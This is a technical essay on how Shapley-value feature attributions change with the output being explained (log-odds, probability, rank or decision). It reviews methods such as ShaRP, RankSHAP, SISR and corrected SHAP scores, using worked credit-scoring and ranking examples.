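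*The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) covers uncertainty about the population's other role, as a source of replacement values. It treats a feature's attribution as a function of the population's distribution and finds its minimum and maximum over a region of plausible distributions. Changing the population that sets the ranks can't move a percentile attribution outside the range of the threshold attributions, because the percentile attribution is an average of them. With the original ten applicants as background data, applicant 0's percentile attribution must be between −0.1 and 0 for A and between −0.85 and 0 for B, whatever the reference population is.

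### Ties

Some analysts define a percentile as the share of the population that scores at or below a case, and others count only half of the ties. In the ten-applicant example, all three definitions happen to give the same attributions. When many people share a score, the attributions can differ a lot.

Suppose a single baseline has a score of 0, feature a adds 1 to the score and feature b adds 2. In the reference population, 20% of people score 0, 60% score 1, 10% score 2 and 10% score 3.

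| Definition of the percentile | Attribution to a | Attribution to b |
|---|---|---|
| Share strictly below | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Share below, plus half of the ties | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Share at or below | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The difference comes from the large group tied at a score of 1. Feature a alone brings the score only up to 1, which adds no percentile points under the strict definition and 60 under the loosest one. Large ties are common because scorecards and small decision trees can produce only a limited number of different scores.

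A ranking that gives everyone a different place needs a rule for breaking ties. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) puts the earlier row of the table first. This makes every rank well defined, but reordering the rows could change an explanation.

### A staircase has no slope

Because F is flat between one member's score and the next, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Shapley values need only the outputs, so this doesn't affect them, but gradient methods would give every feature zero. They need a smoothed version, such as

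F_τ(s) = (1/n) × Σⱼ σ( (s − sⱼ)/τ )

where σ is the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probability. Each jump becomes a gradual rise whose width depends on τ. The slope of F_τ at a given score is an estimate of how densely the population is packed there, so integrated gradients give more weight to the parts of the path where the score passes through a crowd.

The attributions depend on τ. If τ is tiny, nearly all the slope of F_τ is in narrow spikes around the members' scores, and a calculation with few steps can miss them. If τ is much larger than the range of scores, F_τ is almost a straight line over that range, so the attributions have almost the same relative sizes as for the raw score.

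### Explaining a place in a ranking

In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025) argue that explaining scores is not enough when the outcome that matters is a rank. Their software computes Shapley values for an item's score, its rank, or its presence in the top k. For the rank, it replaces some of the item's feature values with values from other items, then sorts the list again with the modified item in place of the original, leaving the other items' values unchanged.

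With the other items fixed, an item is in the top k if its score is higher than the k-th best score among the others, so a top-k attribution is a threshold attribution at that score. Adding up a feature's top-k attributions for every k from 1 to n − 1 gives its attribution for the rank, measured in places gained.

Pliatsika and colleagues give an introductory example of eight college applicants, scored as 0.4 × GPA + 0.4 × SAT + 0.2 × essay. Sorting by the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order as sorting by the full formula. They conclude that the essay matters most to the ranking despite having the smallest weight, because it best separates the top four from the rest.

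Exact attributions for Bob, who ranks first, partly support this. With the other seven applicants as background data, SAT and essay each add 0.343 to his score, while GPA subtracts 0.114. When the output is instead the number of applicants he beats, the essay adds 1.98 places, only slightly more than the 1.76 from SAT, and GPA subtracts 0.60.

The example also depends on how it breaks ties. Eli is fourth by essay only because he is listed before Fay, Leo and Osi, who have the same essay mark. Pliatsika and colleagues point out that raising the essay mark of Dia, who is third, from 4 to 5 would lift her score from 4.4 to 4.6 without changing her rank. But Bob and Cal also score 4.6, so Dia would move to joint first if an applicant's rank depended only on how many others score higher.

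### Texas A&M

A larger example comes from CS Rankings, which ranks 189 US computer science departments by their faculty's publications in four areas. Texas A&M is 34th, with a score of 3.941. For the score, Interdisciplinary research has the largest attribution, followed by AI and Systems, while Theory has a negative one. For the rank, Systems comes first and all four areas help:

| Area | Places gained | Order for rank | Order for score |
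|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 20.78 | 1 | 3 |
| AI | 19.52 | 2 | 2 |
| Interdisciplinary | 18.71 | 3 | 1 |
| Theory | 1.95 | 4 | 4 (negative) |

The gains add up to 60.96 places, which, apart from rounding, matches the department's rise from the middle of the list to 34th. Three of the six pairs of areas change order when gains are measured in rank instead of score, but the top three areas for rank are only about two places apart.

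Theory's attribution probably changes sign because of the reference point. A few top departments have very high scores that raise the average, so more than 70% of departments score below it. Ranks have no such outliers. A publication record that is better than most but below the average can therefore lower a department's score relative to the average department and still improve its rank.

Pliatsika and colleagues conclude from this case that Texas A&M should focus on Interdisciplinary and AI to improve its score, but on Systems to improve its rank. The attributions don't support this advice, because they compare the department's current record with those of other departments and don't measure what it would gain by publishing more. If the other departments stay the same, a higher score can never lead to a worse rank, so whichever improvement raises the score most is also at least as good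 as any other for the rank.

### How far score and rank explanations differ

For the top 20% of departments, score and rank attributions put the areas in the same order. Further down the ranking, the score attributions become small and hard to tell apart. In a random sample of fifty departments, Pliatsika and colleagues found that all four areas had negative score attributions from about rank 61 onwards, but negative rank attributions only from about rank 131. The departments ranked 92nd and 183rd had similar score attributions.

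This happens because scores drop steeply at the top and then level off, running from 18.36 down to 1.03 with an average of 2.72. Most departments score close to the average, so there is little difference from it to divide among the areas, but their ranks are spread evenly.

A simulation in *ShaRP* shows the effect of an uneven population even more clearly. Two features each have a weight of 0.5. One is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Switching the second from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the score, ten times as much as raising the first by one standard deviation. In the ranking, the second feature determines which half an item is in, and the first determines its place within that half. Moving from the bottom of a half to the top therefore gains about as many places as switching halves.

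Differences as large as Texas A&M's may not be typical, though. Averaged over several datasets, *ShaRP*'s score and rank attributions ordered the features similarly, and Pliatsika and colleagues suggest that agreement depends more on the explanation method than on the output being explained. The two attributions can still differ greatly for individual items.

They also tested whether items with similar features and similar ranks get similar explanations, and whether items far apart in the ranking get different ones. Rank attributions did better than score attributions, including those from the SHAP package. But when the test used distances between scores instead of ranks, score attributions did better. These results support explaining whichever output is of interest, rank or score, but don't show that either is better in general.

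Another method in the comparison, DEXER, fits a linear regression to the ranks and explains the regression with SHAP. Its explanations behaved like explanations of the score. Rank changes quickly where scores are crowded and slowly where they are sparse. A linear regression can't reproduce this pattern, so fitting one has much the same effect as smoothing the percentile too heavily.

Pliatsika and colleagues also ranked people in two US states by a model's estimate of the chance that they earn more than $50,000. Hours worked, marital status, age and race had the most influence on ranks in Alaska, while education was much more important in Texas. This difference can't be attributed to the population alone, because the states had separately tuned models, with 100 decision trees for Alaska and 10 for Texas.

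### The user study

A study tested how well 13 people understood rank and score attributions. Seven saw rank attributions for CS Rankings and six saw score attributions, and each answered 22 questions.

| Questions about | Correct, rank group | Correct, score group |
|---|---|---|
| One department | 90% | 86% |
| Why one department outranks another | 57% | 36% |
| Trends across the ranking | 43% | 54% |
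| All questions | 73% | 67% |

The overall gap is a little more than one question per person. The rank group was also slightly more confident (4.15 against 3.90 on a five-point scale), but in both groups confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy on the harder questions. Some people in the score group came to distrust the ranking, and several said they needed to see multiple explanations to make sense of it. Pliatsika and colleagues call the results preliminary, and with groups this small, one or two unusual participants could account for the difference.

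### One item, two items or the whole list

*ShaRP* can also explain why one item outranks another by using the lower-ranked item as the baseline. Georgia Tech is fifth in CS Rankings and Stanford is sixth, although Stanford has higher values in every area except Systems. Systems moves Georgia Tech up by five places relative to Stanford, and the other areas cancel most of that gain.

*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) also recommends explaining pairs, but it converts each factor's signed contribution to the margin between two items into a non-negative share, with the shares adding up to one. Two strong factors that favour opposite items therefore both count as influential, even if they cancel out in the margin. Any strictly increasing transformation of the score preserves the winner of each pair, but a nonlinear one can change the size of the margin and therefore the shares.

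*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2025) explains a whole list, the ordered documents that a search engine returns, using words as the features. Shapley values divide up a single number, so the paper uses NDCG, a standard measure of search quality. NDCG adds up the relevance of the documents, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides by the best possible total. The coalition value is the NDCG of the list that the search engine produces when only some of the words are present. The attributions therefore add up to the gain in the list's quality from including all the words.

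A feature can matter for one document's rank but not for the order of the whole list. Suppose every page in a set of search results contains the word "car", and the word adds the same amount to each page's score. Removing it from one page would lower that page's rank, so an explanation of that rank gives the word credit. *RankSHAP* removes the word from all the pages at once, which leaves their order unchanged, so the word gets an attribution of zero.

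Chowdhury and colleagues note that *ShaRP* doesn't produce attributions for entire lists. Pliatsika and colleagues object that list explanations don't suit lending or hiring, where each person needs an explanation of their own result.

A strictly increasing transformation of the search engine's scores leaves every list in the same order, so *RankSHAP*'s attributions don't change if people have labelled the documents' relevance. Without such labels, the method can use the search engine's own scores as a measure of relevance. A nonlinear transformation then changes the NDCG and may change the order of the attributions.

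Chowdhury and colleagues tested their attributions by using them to rebuild the search engine's order. For the top ten passages ranked by a model based on BERT, a neural language model, the order rebuilt from *RankSHAP* attributions had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the original, compared with 0.45 for the next-best method. In another test, 30 people saw five passages with attributions and tried to put them in the model's order. Their average correlation with the true order was 0.56 with *RankSHAP*, 0.52 with the next-best method and 0.23 with random attributions, so readers could work out part of the order from the passages alone.

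*CQD-SHAP* (2025) adapts the kind of formula that *RankSHAP* uses for whole lists so that it measures one item's change in rank. It explains the answers to database queries that combine stored facts with a neural model's predictions. It compares an answer's rank when every part of the query uses the predictions with its rank when every part uses only the stored facts, then divides the difference among the parts.

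The choice between these outputs also affects how hard it is to compute exact attributions. Standke and colleagues attribute changes in a ranking to the weights in its formula, and they extend their results to whole columns of data. When the score is a sum of reasonably small whole numbers, exact attributions take polynomial time for one item's position and for the number of pairs that swap order. Both outputs are sums of comparisons between two items, so linearity allows each pair to be handled separately. Exact attributions are #P-hard for whether an item makes the top k, which depends on many comparisons at once.

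## Is the change a defect or a correct answer to another question?

Texas A&M's top area was Interdisciplinary research when the output was its score, and Systems when the output was its rank. Neither calculation contained a mistake. People disagree about whether an attribution method should behave this way. Some accept the answer on every scale as correct, some think only one scale is right, and others see the differences as a distortion that a better method would remove.

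### A different question on each scale

Shapley values explain the difference between a model's output and a reference output. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, interpret them as answering why a case has this output rather than the average one. With a single baseline, the reference is the baseline's output. In the credit example, the question could be why the log-odds are 1 rather than −3, why the probability is 0.731 rather than 0.047, or why the lender declines one applicant and approves the other. All three questions compare the same two applicants but concern different amounts, so there is no obvious reason for the features' shares to match.

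SHAP's documentation leaves the choice of scale to the user. Choosing probability means treating even strong evidence as unimportant once a prediction is nearly certain. Whether that makes sense depends on the use. A bank that phones customers about suspicious payments would hardly care about the difference between 98% and 99.99%. But a bank that freezes accounts automatically would wrongly freeze one account in 50 at 98%, compared with one in 10,000 at 99.99%.

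The axioms behind the Shapley value don't determine this choice. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) points out that the axioms govern how a method divides coalition values, not which ones it uses. A good division rule therefore can't correct a bad choice of coalition values. The paper recommends first choosing a quantity worth studying, then coalition values that equal that quantity when all features are included, and only then a rule for dividing it.

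Nguyen proposes that every attribution for a language model should come with five facts: the score it explains, what the analyst held fixed, the output in question, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words before "noir" helped the model predict it, so they deserve credit if the question is how the model chose its next word. If the question is which part of the prompt accounts for "noir", the answer is "black". Changing the score also changes the question, and Nguyen found that this change alone alters how the prompt's tokens rank.

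On this view, some disputes between methods disappear because the methods address different questions. A test of an attribution must also match the question its method addresses. Under Nguyen's rule, the test changes only the features that can receive credit and measures the effect on the score that the attribution explains.

### Which feature mattered?

A declined applicant wants to know which parts of the credit record mattered and is unlikely to ask about log-odds or probability. An explanation that depends on an unstated choice of units looks like an evasion.

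People also mean different things by "mattered". Kumar and colleagues discuss an example from philosophy about beetles that grow long wings if the temperature is right and they have at least one of two mutations. People asked why a beetle with both mutations has long wings tend to name the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. The Shapley values for "long wings or not" are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the mutations still get a third of the credit between them. Changing the scale can't bring these shares closer to people's answer, because the shares stay the same when an output has only two values.

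A feature's attribution doesn't show how to change the feature to raise the score, whatever the output scale. Suppose a model has one feature, x, with mean 0 and variance 1, and its score is 2 − (x − 1)². Someone with x = 1 has a score of 2, and the average score is 0, so the feature's attribution is 2. Kumar and colleagues note that this person might conclude that raising x would raise the score further, but 1 is already the best possible value. The attribution stays positive on any strictly increasing scale, so rescaling the score this way doesn't prevent the misreading.

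The more serious objection is that a free choice of scale lets the explainer choose which feature appears most important. In the credit example with two warning signs and an aggravating feature, a lender who wanted to draw attention away from the warning signs could report log-odds, which put the aggravating feature first. A lender with the opposite preference could report probability, and both explanations would be accurate.

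Readers may not notice that the choice of scale affects the attributions. Kumar and colleagues cite an interview and survey study in which many data scientists did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents but still used one to judge whether a model was ready for use. They also describe fieldwork at a company where managers declared a model useful because some of its most heavily weighted features matched their intuitions. An analyst who could pick the scale after seeing the charts could easily please such readers.

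Stating the score shows readers which one was used, but doesn't determine which one should be used. Nguyen acknowledges that the proposal doesn't prescribe a score for every application. A reader who sees "log-odds" under a chart also doesn't learn that another feature would have ranked first if the chart had used probability.

The argument that each scale corresponds to its own question also justifies only the scales that somebody has a reason to care about, and most increasing transformations are not among them. In the earlier tree with three features, stretching a few steps between outputs could produce any of the six feature rankings, but nobody had asked a question in those stretched units. People do have reasons to care about log-odds, probability, rank, a decision and expected cost, which leaves far fewer scales to choose from. Attributions can still differ between these scales, so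 the explainer keeps some freedom.

### The case for log-odds

One way to remove that freedom is to declare a single scale correct. The best candidate for a classifier is log-odds, because evidence adds up on that scale. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of default after learning a fact x are

log-odds after = log-odds before + log[ P(x | default) / P(x | no default) ]

The last term measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose a certain payment record is seven times as common among people who default as among people who don't. It then multiplies anyone's odds of default by seven, which adds 1.95 to the log-odds:

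| Probability before | Probability after | Rise in log-odds | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.269 | 1.95 | 0.219 |
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 1.95 | 0.375 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 1.95 | 0.043 |

The record is equally strong evidence in every row, but its attribution for probability varies widely with what else the lender knows. Someone who wants to know how much a feature contributed in its own right can reasonably call that a flaw. Lenders have long used this kind of sum under the name "weight of evidence".

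However, two facts contribute separate amounts to the sum only if they are independent both among people who default and among people who don't. Two warning signs that usually reflect the same problem don't meet this condition, because the second adds little once the first is known. A model can also contain interactions in log-odds, as the first credit example did. In either case, log-odds are still a meaningful scale, but the facts no longer contribute separate amounts, which was the reason for singling out log-odds.

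### The case for the output people use

The other candidate is the output that the model's users act on. Suppose a lender would lose all of a $10,000 loan if the borrower defaulted. Raising the probability of default from 0.05 to 0.10 adds $500 to the expected loss, and so does raising it from 0.50 to 0.55. In log-odds, however, the first change is nearly four times as large as the second (0.75 against 0.20).

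Medical statisticians met this choice long before anyone attributed the outputs of neural networks. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, note that differences in probability translate directly into numbers of people at risk, which is often what matters for public health. They discuss a study of lung cancer, smoking and asbestos:

| Exposure | Risk relative to neither |
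|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 |
| Smoking only | 21.7 |
| Asbestos only | 10.2 |
| Both | 43.1 |

People exposed to both smoking and asbestos would have a relative risk of 30.9 if the extra risks added up, and 221.3 if the risks multiplied. The observed relative risk of 43.1 is above the sum but far below the product, so the two exposures reinforce each other on the relative-risk scale and weaken each other on the logarithmic scale. A Shapley value would split a positive interaction between them on the first scale and a negative one on the second.

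The investigators wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. That depends on how many cancers would be prevented, so they needed the additive scale. Smoking raised the relative risk by 20.7 without asbestos and by 32.9 with it, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the data gave no clear reason for a special programme. Berrington de González and Cox add that biological knowledge rarely favours one scale over the other, so the choice depends on the purpose of the study.

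The arguments for evidence and for use support different scales, and neither refutes the other. Asking which output the model was trained to produce doesn't settle the choice, because training can involve both scales. A boosted credit model, for example, adds up its trees in log-odds, but its training compares the resulting probabilities with what borrowers did. The same difficulty arose in the dispute over logits and softmax probabilities.

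A model's use doesn't determine a single scale either, because one lender may use the same model's probability to set the interest rate, a cutoff to decide who gets a loan, and rank to decide whom the collections department calls first. Once someone has specified the use, it is a strong reason for choosing a scale and can rule out one that is merely convenient, but it can't show that one scale is right for the model regardless of use. Il Idrissi and colleagues also observe that there is no ground truth against which to compare different ways of dividing an output, so experiments alone can't settle the question.

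### Learning a scale on which features add up

*Beyond Additivity*, by the statistician Jialai She, instead treats the sensitivity to scale as a distortion and tries to remove it by learning a scale from the coalition values. The method is called Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR).

SISR starts from another way to define the Shapley value. Shift the coalition values so that the empty set has a value of zero, and try to approximate each v(S) by a sum of one fixed number per feature in S. The Shapley values are the numbers that minimise

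Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − Σᵢ φᵢ ]²

where the inner sum covers the features in S. The weights are

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The full set's weight is infinite, which forces the attributions to add up exactly. In other words, the Shapley values are the best additive summary of the coalition values, and the summary can be poor if the features interact.

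*Beyond Additivity* improves the fit by bending the scale. It looks for an increasing transformation T and contributions γᵢ that minimise

Σ w(S) × [ T(v(S)) − Σᵢ γᵢ ]²

The squares of the contributions must add up to 1, because otherwise T could fit perfectly by turning everything into zero. The user also limits how many features can have non-zero contributions, which is why the method is called "sparse".

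The algorithm stores one transformed value for each coalition and alternates between two steps:

1. It keeps the transformed values fixed and adjusts the contributions to fit them better. After each adjustment, it keeps only the largest contributions, up to the user's limit, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains so that the squares add up to 1.
2. It keeps the contributions fixed and adds them up for each coalition. It then sorts the coalitions by their original values and finds the sequence closest to these sums that never falls. Where a sum is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces the offending neighbours with their weighted average.

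The algorithm repeats the steps until the results settle. The adjustments in the first step provably never make the fit worse, whatever the starting point. The algorithm may still miss the best possible fit, because the limits on the contributions could leave it stuck at one that is merely good.

In simulations where an increasing transformation made the values additive apart from noise, SISR could recover that transformation. In one set of tests with three relevant features, ten features in total and very little noise, SISR found all three, and its contributions matched the true ones with a score of 99.6, where 100 is a perfect match. When the same set of tests used 25 features in total and the most noise, SISR found 62% of the relevant features on average, and the match score fell to 52.1.

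### Results on four datasets

The coalition values in *Beyond Additivity* measure how well a model performs with only some of its features, not what it outputs for a single applicant or house. The experiments are therefore about how important features are to a model in general, and the scale they change is that of a performance measure.

For the Boston housing data, She trained boosted trees to predict house prices and measured performance both as the negative of the mean squared error and as exp(−c × error), where c is 50 divided by the largest error of any set of features. Ordinary Shapley values changed considerably between the two measures. Distance to employment centres went from a minor feature to a leading one, and several features, including whether an area borders the Charles River, got negative attributions. SISR's contributions kept essentially the same pattern.

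The second measure rises very unevenly as the error falls. Cutting the error from its largest value to a tenth of that raises the measure from almost 0 to 0.007, and then halving the error raises it to 0.08. Most of the credit therefore goes to the last improvements to an already good model. The ordinary Shapley values may well have changed because they measured something different, namely which features turn good predictions into excellent ones. SISR removes that information along with the distortion.

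*Beyond Additivity* used the South German Credit data, with 1,000 borrowers and 20 features, to compare the model's log-likelihood with an exponential version that represents strong aversion to risk. Duration of residence had a negative attribution under log-likelihood and one nearly four times as large under the exponential version. SISR put it near zero both times. A full calculation would have needed over a million coalitions, but the paper sampled 1,000. It suggests sampling error as the likely reason its ordinary attributions differ from those in an earlier analysis of the same data. The example therefore mixes the effect of the scale with sampling error.

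The diabetes data cover 768 women of Pima heritage and eight measurements. When the measure changed from log-likelihood to likelihood, ordinary Shapley values made many features look almost as important as blood glucose and gave the number of pregnancies a negative attribution. SISR's results hardly changed. But the two methods already differed on the log-likelihood scale, where SISR gave a noticeably larger attribution to a score for family history of diabetes.

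The prostate cancer example uses only one measure, the R² of a regression that predicts the logarithm of tumour volume. SISR and the ordinary Shapley values agree on the top two of the eight predictors. The ordinary values rank invasion of the seminal vesicles third, with more than 10% of the total, but SISR attributes almost nothing to it.

She supports SISR's answer with other statistical checks. Two stepwise procedures drop seminal vesicle invasion, another method selects it last, and its p-value in the full regression is 0.6. These checks mostly test whether a predictor adds anything once related predictors are in the model. A Shapley value also counts what it adds when those predictors are absent, so a predictor that duplicates others can fail every check and still get credit. The checks therefore show that the model can do without seminal vesicle invasion, but not that 10% was wrong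 as a Shapley attribution.

### Stability that comes from the design

SISR's stability in the two-measure experiments is less impressive than it looks. Its transformed values must keep the order of the original coalition values, which otherwise affect only the algorithm's starting point. The weights in the fit depend only on coalition size. In each experiment, the second performance measure was an increasing function of the first, so the order of the coalitions was the same and SISR was solving the same problem twice.

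A correct implementation should therefore give nearly the same result both times, whether or not that result describes the model well. For example, a method that gave every feature the same contribution would be perfectly stable.

The first credit example shows that a stable attribution need not be correct. Its log-odds, shifted to start at zero, are 0 for neither feature, 1 for utilisation, 2 for missed payments and 4 for both. Relabelling the last value as 3 makes the features additive, with contributions of 1 and 2. Relabelling the last two values as 10 and 11 also makes them additive, with contributions of 1 and 10. Any two positive contributions are possible, as long as the one for missed payments is larger.

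Nothing in these data makes one SISR solution better than another, so the result depends on the numerical settings. The algorithm can't use an infinite weight for the full set, so *Beyond Additivity* suggests ten times the largest ordinary weight. With that setting, the published steps give utilisation 49.4% of the total and missed payments 50.6%. The shares are almost the same if the calculation starts from probabilities. With a multiplier of 1 instead of 10, they are about 45% and 55%. The ordinary Shapley values in log-odds were 37.5% and 62.5%.

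The contributions are least constrained when there are only two features, and SISR was designed for more. Additional features add constraints, such as whether the first two together outperform the third, which narrow the range of contributions that fit. It is worth checking how much the contributions can still vary in a real dataset, for instance by running the algorithm from several starting points.

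Even this built-in stability wouldn't fully carry over to single predictions explained with background data. Averaging over that data can order the coalition values differently on each scale, as it did in the SHAP package's example, and SISR would then be solving two different problems.

### Interactions that no rescaling can remove

The idea behind SISR is much older than feature attribution. In *Analysis of factorial experiments by estimating monotone transformations of the data*, Kruskal (1965) studied experiments that vary several factors at once and proposed finding the increasing transformation of the data that leaves the smallest squared error after fitting a simple model, so that the model might no longer need interaction terms.

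Statisticians call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Suppose people's chance of recalling a word falls over time from 0.95 to 0.85 under one condition and from 0.70 to 0.50 under another. Forgetting seems faster under the second condition, where the chance drops by 0.20 rather than 0.10. In log-odds, the drop is 1.21 under the first condition and 0.85 under the second, so forgetting seems faster under the first. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) argued to psychologists that a claim about which memories fade faster means nothing until someone says how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of recalling it.

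Some interactions remain under every increasing transformation. In a British study that Berrington de González and Cox describe, women of normal weight who had used a certain hormone therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of those who hadn't. Among obese women, the ratio was 0.67. The therapy was associated with higher risk in one group and lower risk in the other, and an increasing transformation can't change the direction of either difference. Loftus calls this pattern a crossover. It can be hard to tell from noisy data whether an interaction is removable, and Dunn and Anderson (2024) treat this as a statistical testing problem in *The monotonic linear model*.

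For attributions, this distinction seriously limits the third view. If features are additive on one scale, their attributions keep the same signs and signed order on every strictly increasing scale. So if rescaling the coalition values reverses that order or changes a sign, no strictly increasing transformation can make the features additive. In the tree with three features, for example, a alone gives a lower output than b alone, but a with c gives a higher output than b with c. If the features' contributions added up, a would give the lower output both times or the higher output both times.

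An exact additive scale exists only where no increasing rescaling can change the signed order of the attributions. The attributions for the Boston data changed sign between two increasing measures, so no scale makes those coalition values exactly additive. SISR's remaining error there comes from either noise in the estimates or real interaction. *Beyond Additivity* argues that apparent interactions often come from a distorted measure of performance. A stable set of contributions can't show which explanation is right, and the size of the remaining error would be more informative.

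An additive scale can still determine the sizes of the contributions and their order by absolute value. In a logistic regression, for example, switching from log-odds to probability can change that order. The model is additive in log-odds, which is a reason to prefer that scale if the aim is a simple account of the model.

The way SISR handles ties can hide a pure interaction. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of features, where the coalition value is zero until every feature is present. No strictly increasing transformation makes this additive, because contributions that are each zero would have to sum to a nonzero total. But SISR, as published, compares only coalitions with different values, so it may assign different transformed values to coalitions that were tied at zero. Equal contributions would then fit perfectly, even though the output comes entirely from the interaction.

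A good fit is weak evidence that the true process is additive. Birnbaum (1982) pointed out that results can be rescaled to be additive whenever their order is consistent with a sum, even if the true process multiplies its factors. Birnbaum also gave an example of data that clearly violated the assumptions, but one published procedure would still have removed the interaction.

Berrington de González and Cox put interpretability ahead of additivity. They would be reluctant to take the cube root of a measurement to remove an interaction unless the measurement was a volume. A transformation learned by SISR produces values with no units. It might help show whether a simple account of the model exists, but telling a loan applicant that missed payments added 0.7 to the transformed output would hardly be useful.

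### Scores that keep only "same" or "different"

Another way to escape the choice of scale is to discard the sizes of the outputs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, propose corrected SHAP scores that do this. Their motive is a small regression tree in which ordinary SHAP scores seem plainly wrong:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
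| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case being explained is the last row, and the background data give all four rows equal weight. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. Yet feature 1 gets a score of zero and feature 2 gets 0.25. Fixing feature 1 before feature 2 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) generalises the example and shows that feature 2's misleading score can be arbitrarily large.

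Feature 1's score is exactly zero because the step from −0.5 to 1 is three times as long as the step from 1 to 1.5, and that ratio depends on the scale. Passing the outputs through the curve that converts log-odds to probability gives feature 1 a score of 0.012 and feature 2 a score of 0.055. Feature 2 still comes first, so rescaling alone doesn't necessarily repair the example.

The corrected scores replace the average output with a stricter test, which gives a coalition a value of 1 if fixing its features guarantees an output similar to the explained one, whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. "Similar" means the same class for a classifier, and a difference no greater than a chosen tolerance for a numerical output. The scores are the Shapley values of this two-valued game. With a tolerance of 0.25 in the example, fixing feature 1 is enough and fixing feature 2 isn't,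 so the scores are 1 and 0.

These scores give a feature zero exactly when it belongs to no smallest set of features that is enough to fix the output. Renaming a classifier's classes or giving them other numbers doesn't change the scores, because the scores depend only on whether the class stays the same. This stability is stronger than SISR's, which requires the order of the coalition values to be preserved.

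For numerical outputs, the attributions still depend on the scale, because two outputs count as similar when they differ by no more than a set tolerance. Létoffé and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their example and treat 1.5 as different from 1, although their definition counts a difference of exactly 0.5 as similar. Under the definition as written, fixing either feature is enough, and each gets a score of one half. The meaning of a tolerance also depends on the scale. Half a unit of log-odds is about 12 percentage points near even odds and less than one point near a probability of 0.99.

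Setting the tolerance to zero avoids this problem, but the scores are then stable because they no longer distinguish a large effect from a tiny one. If changing any one feature the model uses can alter the explained output at least slightly, only the full set of those features guarantees the same output, so they all get equal scores. In the first credit example, utilisation and missed payments would each get one half if they could take only the values 0 and 1.

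The test also discards direction and frequency. Corrected scores are never negative, so an applicant can't learn from them which features raised the estimated risk and which lowered it. One exception among a million possible records has the same effect on a coalition's value as half a million exceptions.

The strict test is also slow, because computing its scores is NP-hard even for some kinds of model whose ordinary SHAP scores take only polynomial time. Létoffé and colleagues offer a faster version that runs the SHAP software on the question "Is the output similar to the explained one?" and averages the answers. They tried it on all 112 possible cases for six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the faster version never did.

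The version that is easier to compute lacks the strict test's guarantee, because ordinary SHAP scores can mislead even for models with yes-or-no outputs. For a declined applicant, both versions check whether the lender would also decline other records, so they explain the decision rather than the log-odds or the probability.

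## Choosing the output and confirming what the software explained

One credit model can serve an analyst who weighs evidence, a manager who budgets for losses, an applicant who wants to know why the bank rejected the application, and a clerk who decides whom to call first, but each would use a different output.

| Use | Output to explain | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing evidence of default | Log-odds | Independent pieces of evidence add up, even near certainty | Tiny changes in probability near 0 or 1 can outweigh everything else |
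| Estimating losses or numbers of cases | Probability | Attributions convert directly into money or people | A feature looks weak once others have nearly settled the outcome |
| Accounting for a refusal | Yes-or-no decision | This is the outcome the applicant received | The shares can jump when the cutoff moves |
| Accounting for a place in a queue | Percentile rank | Attributions are in places gained or lost | They depend on who else is in the queue |

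Log-odds suit someone who will combine the model's evidence with other evidence. For example, a fraud investigator might want to compare the attributions with the weight of evidence from a phone check.

Probability is a suitable output to explain when budgeting for losses. If the lender in the two-feature credit example would lose $10,000 on a default, multiplying the probability attributions of 0.267 and 0.417 by that amount attributes $2,670 of the extra expected loss to utilisation and $4,170 to missed payments. This works because the amount at stake is the same for every combination of features. If the size of the loan is a feature, the expected loss can rise while the probability falls, and the lender should explain the expected loss directly. The dollar figures also depend on the probabilities being accurate. If borrowers with a forecast of 10% actually default 20% of the time, the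 total budget will be wrong, and dividing it differently among the features won't correct it.

Attributions for the decision can be erratic, even though it looks like the natural output for explaining a refusal. In the same example, the four coalition values are −3, −2, −1 and 1 in log-odds. With the cutoff at −2.5, either feature alone is enough for a refusal, so each gets half the credit. With the cutoff at −1.5, missed payments get all the credit. With the cutoff at 0, a refusal requires both features, so each gets half. Utilisation's share therefore goes from one half to zero and back as the lender becomes more lenient, although the model and the applicant stay the same. The log-odds and probability attributions don't depend on the cutoff.

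### Reasons for a credit refusal

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, explain a refusal by comparing the declined applicant with an approved one. They use single-baseline Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds between the two applicants among the features. They prefer log-odds because lenders usually fit their models on that scale and the models are likely to be simpler on it, but they add that the same argument works with probabilities. They treat the choice of scale as a matter of convenience, but it can also change which reason comes first, as the earlier reversals show.

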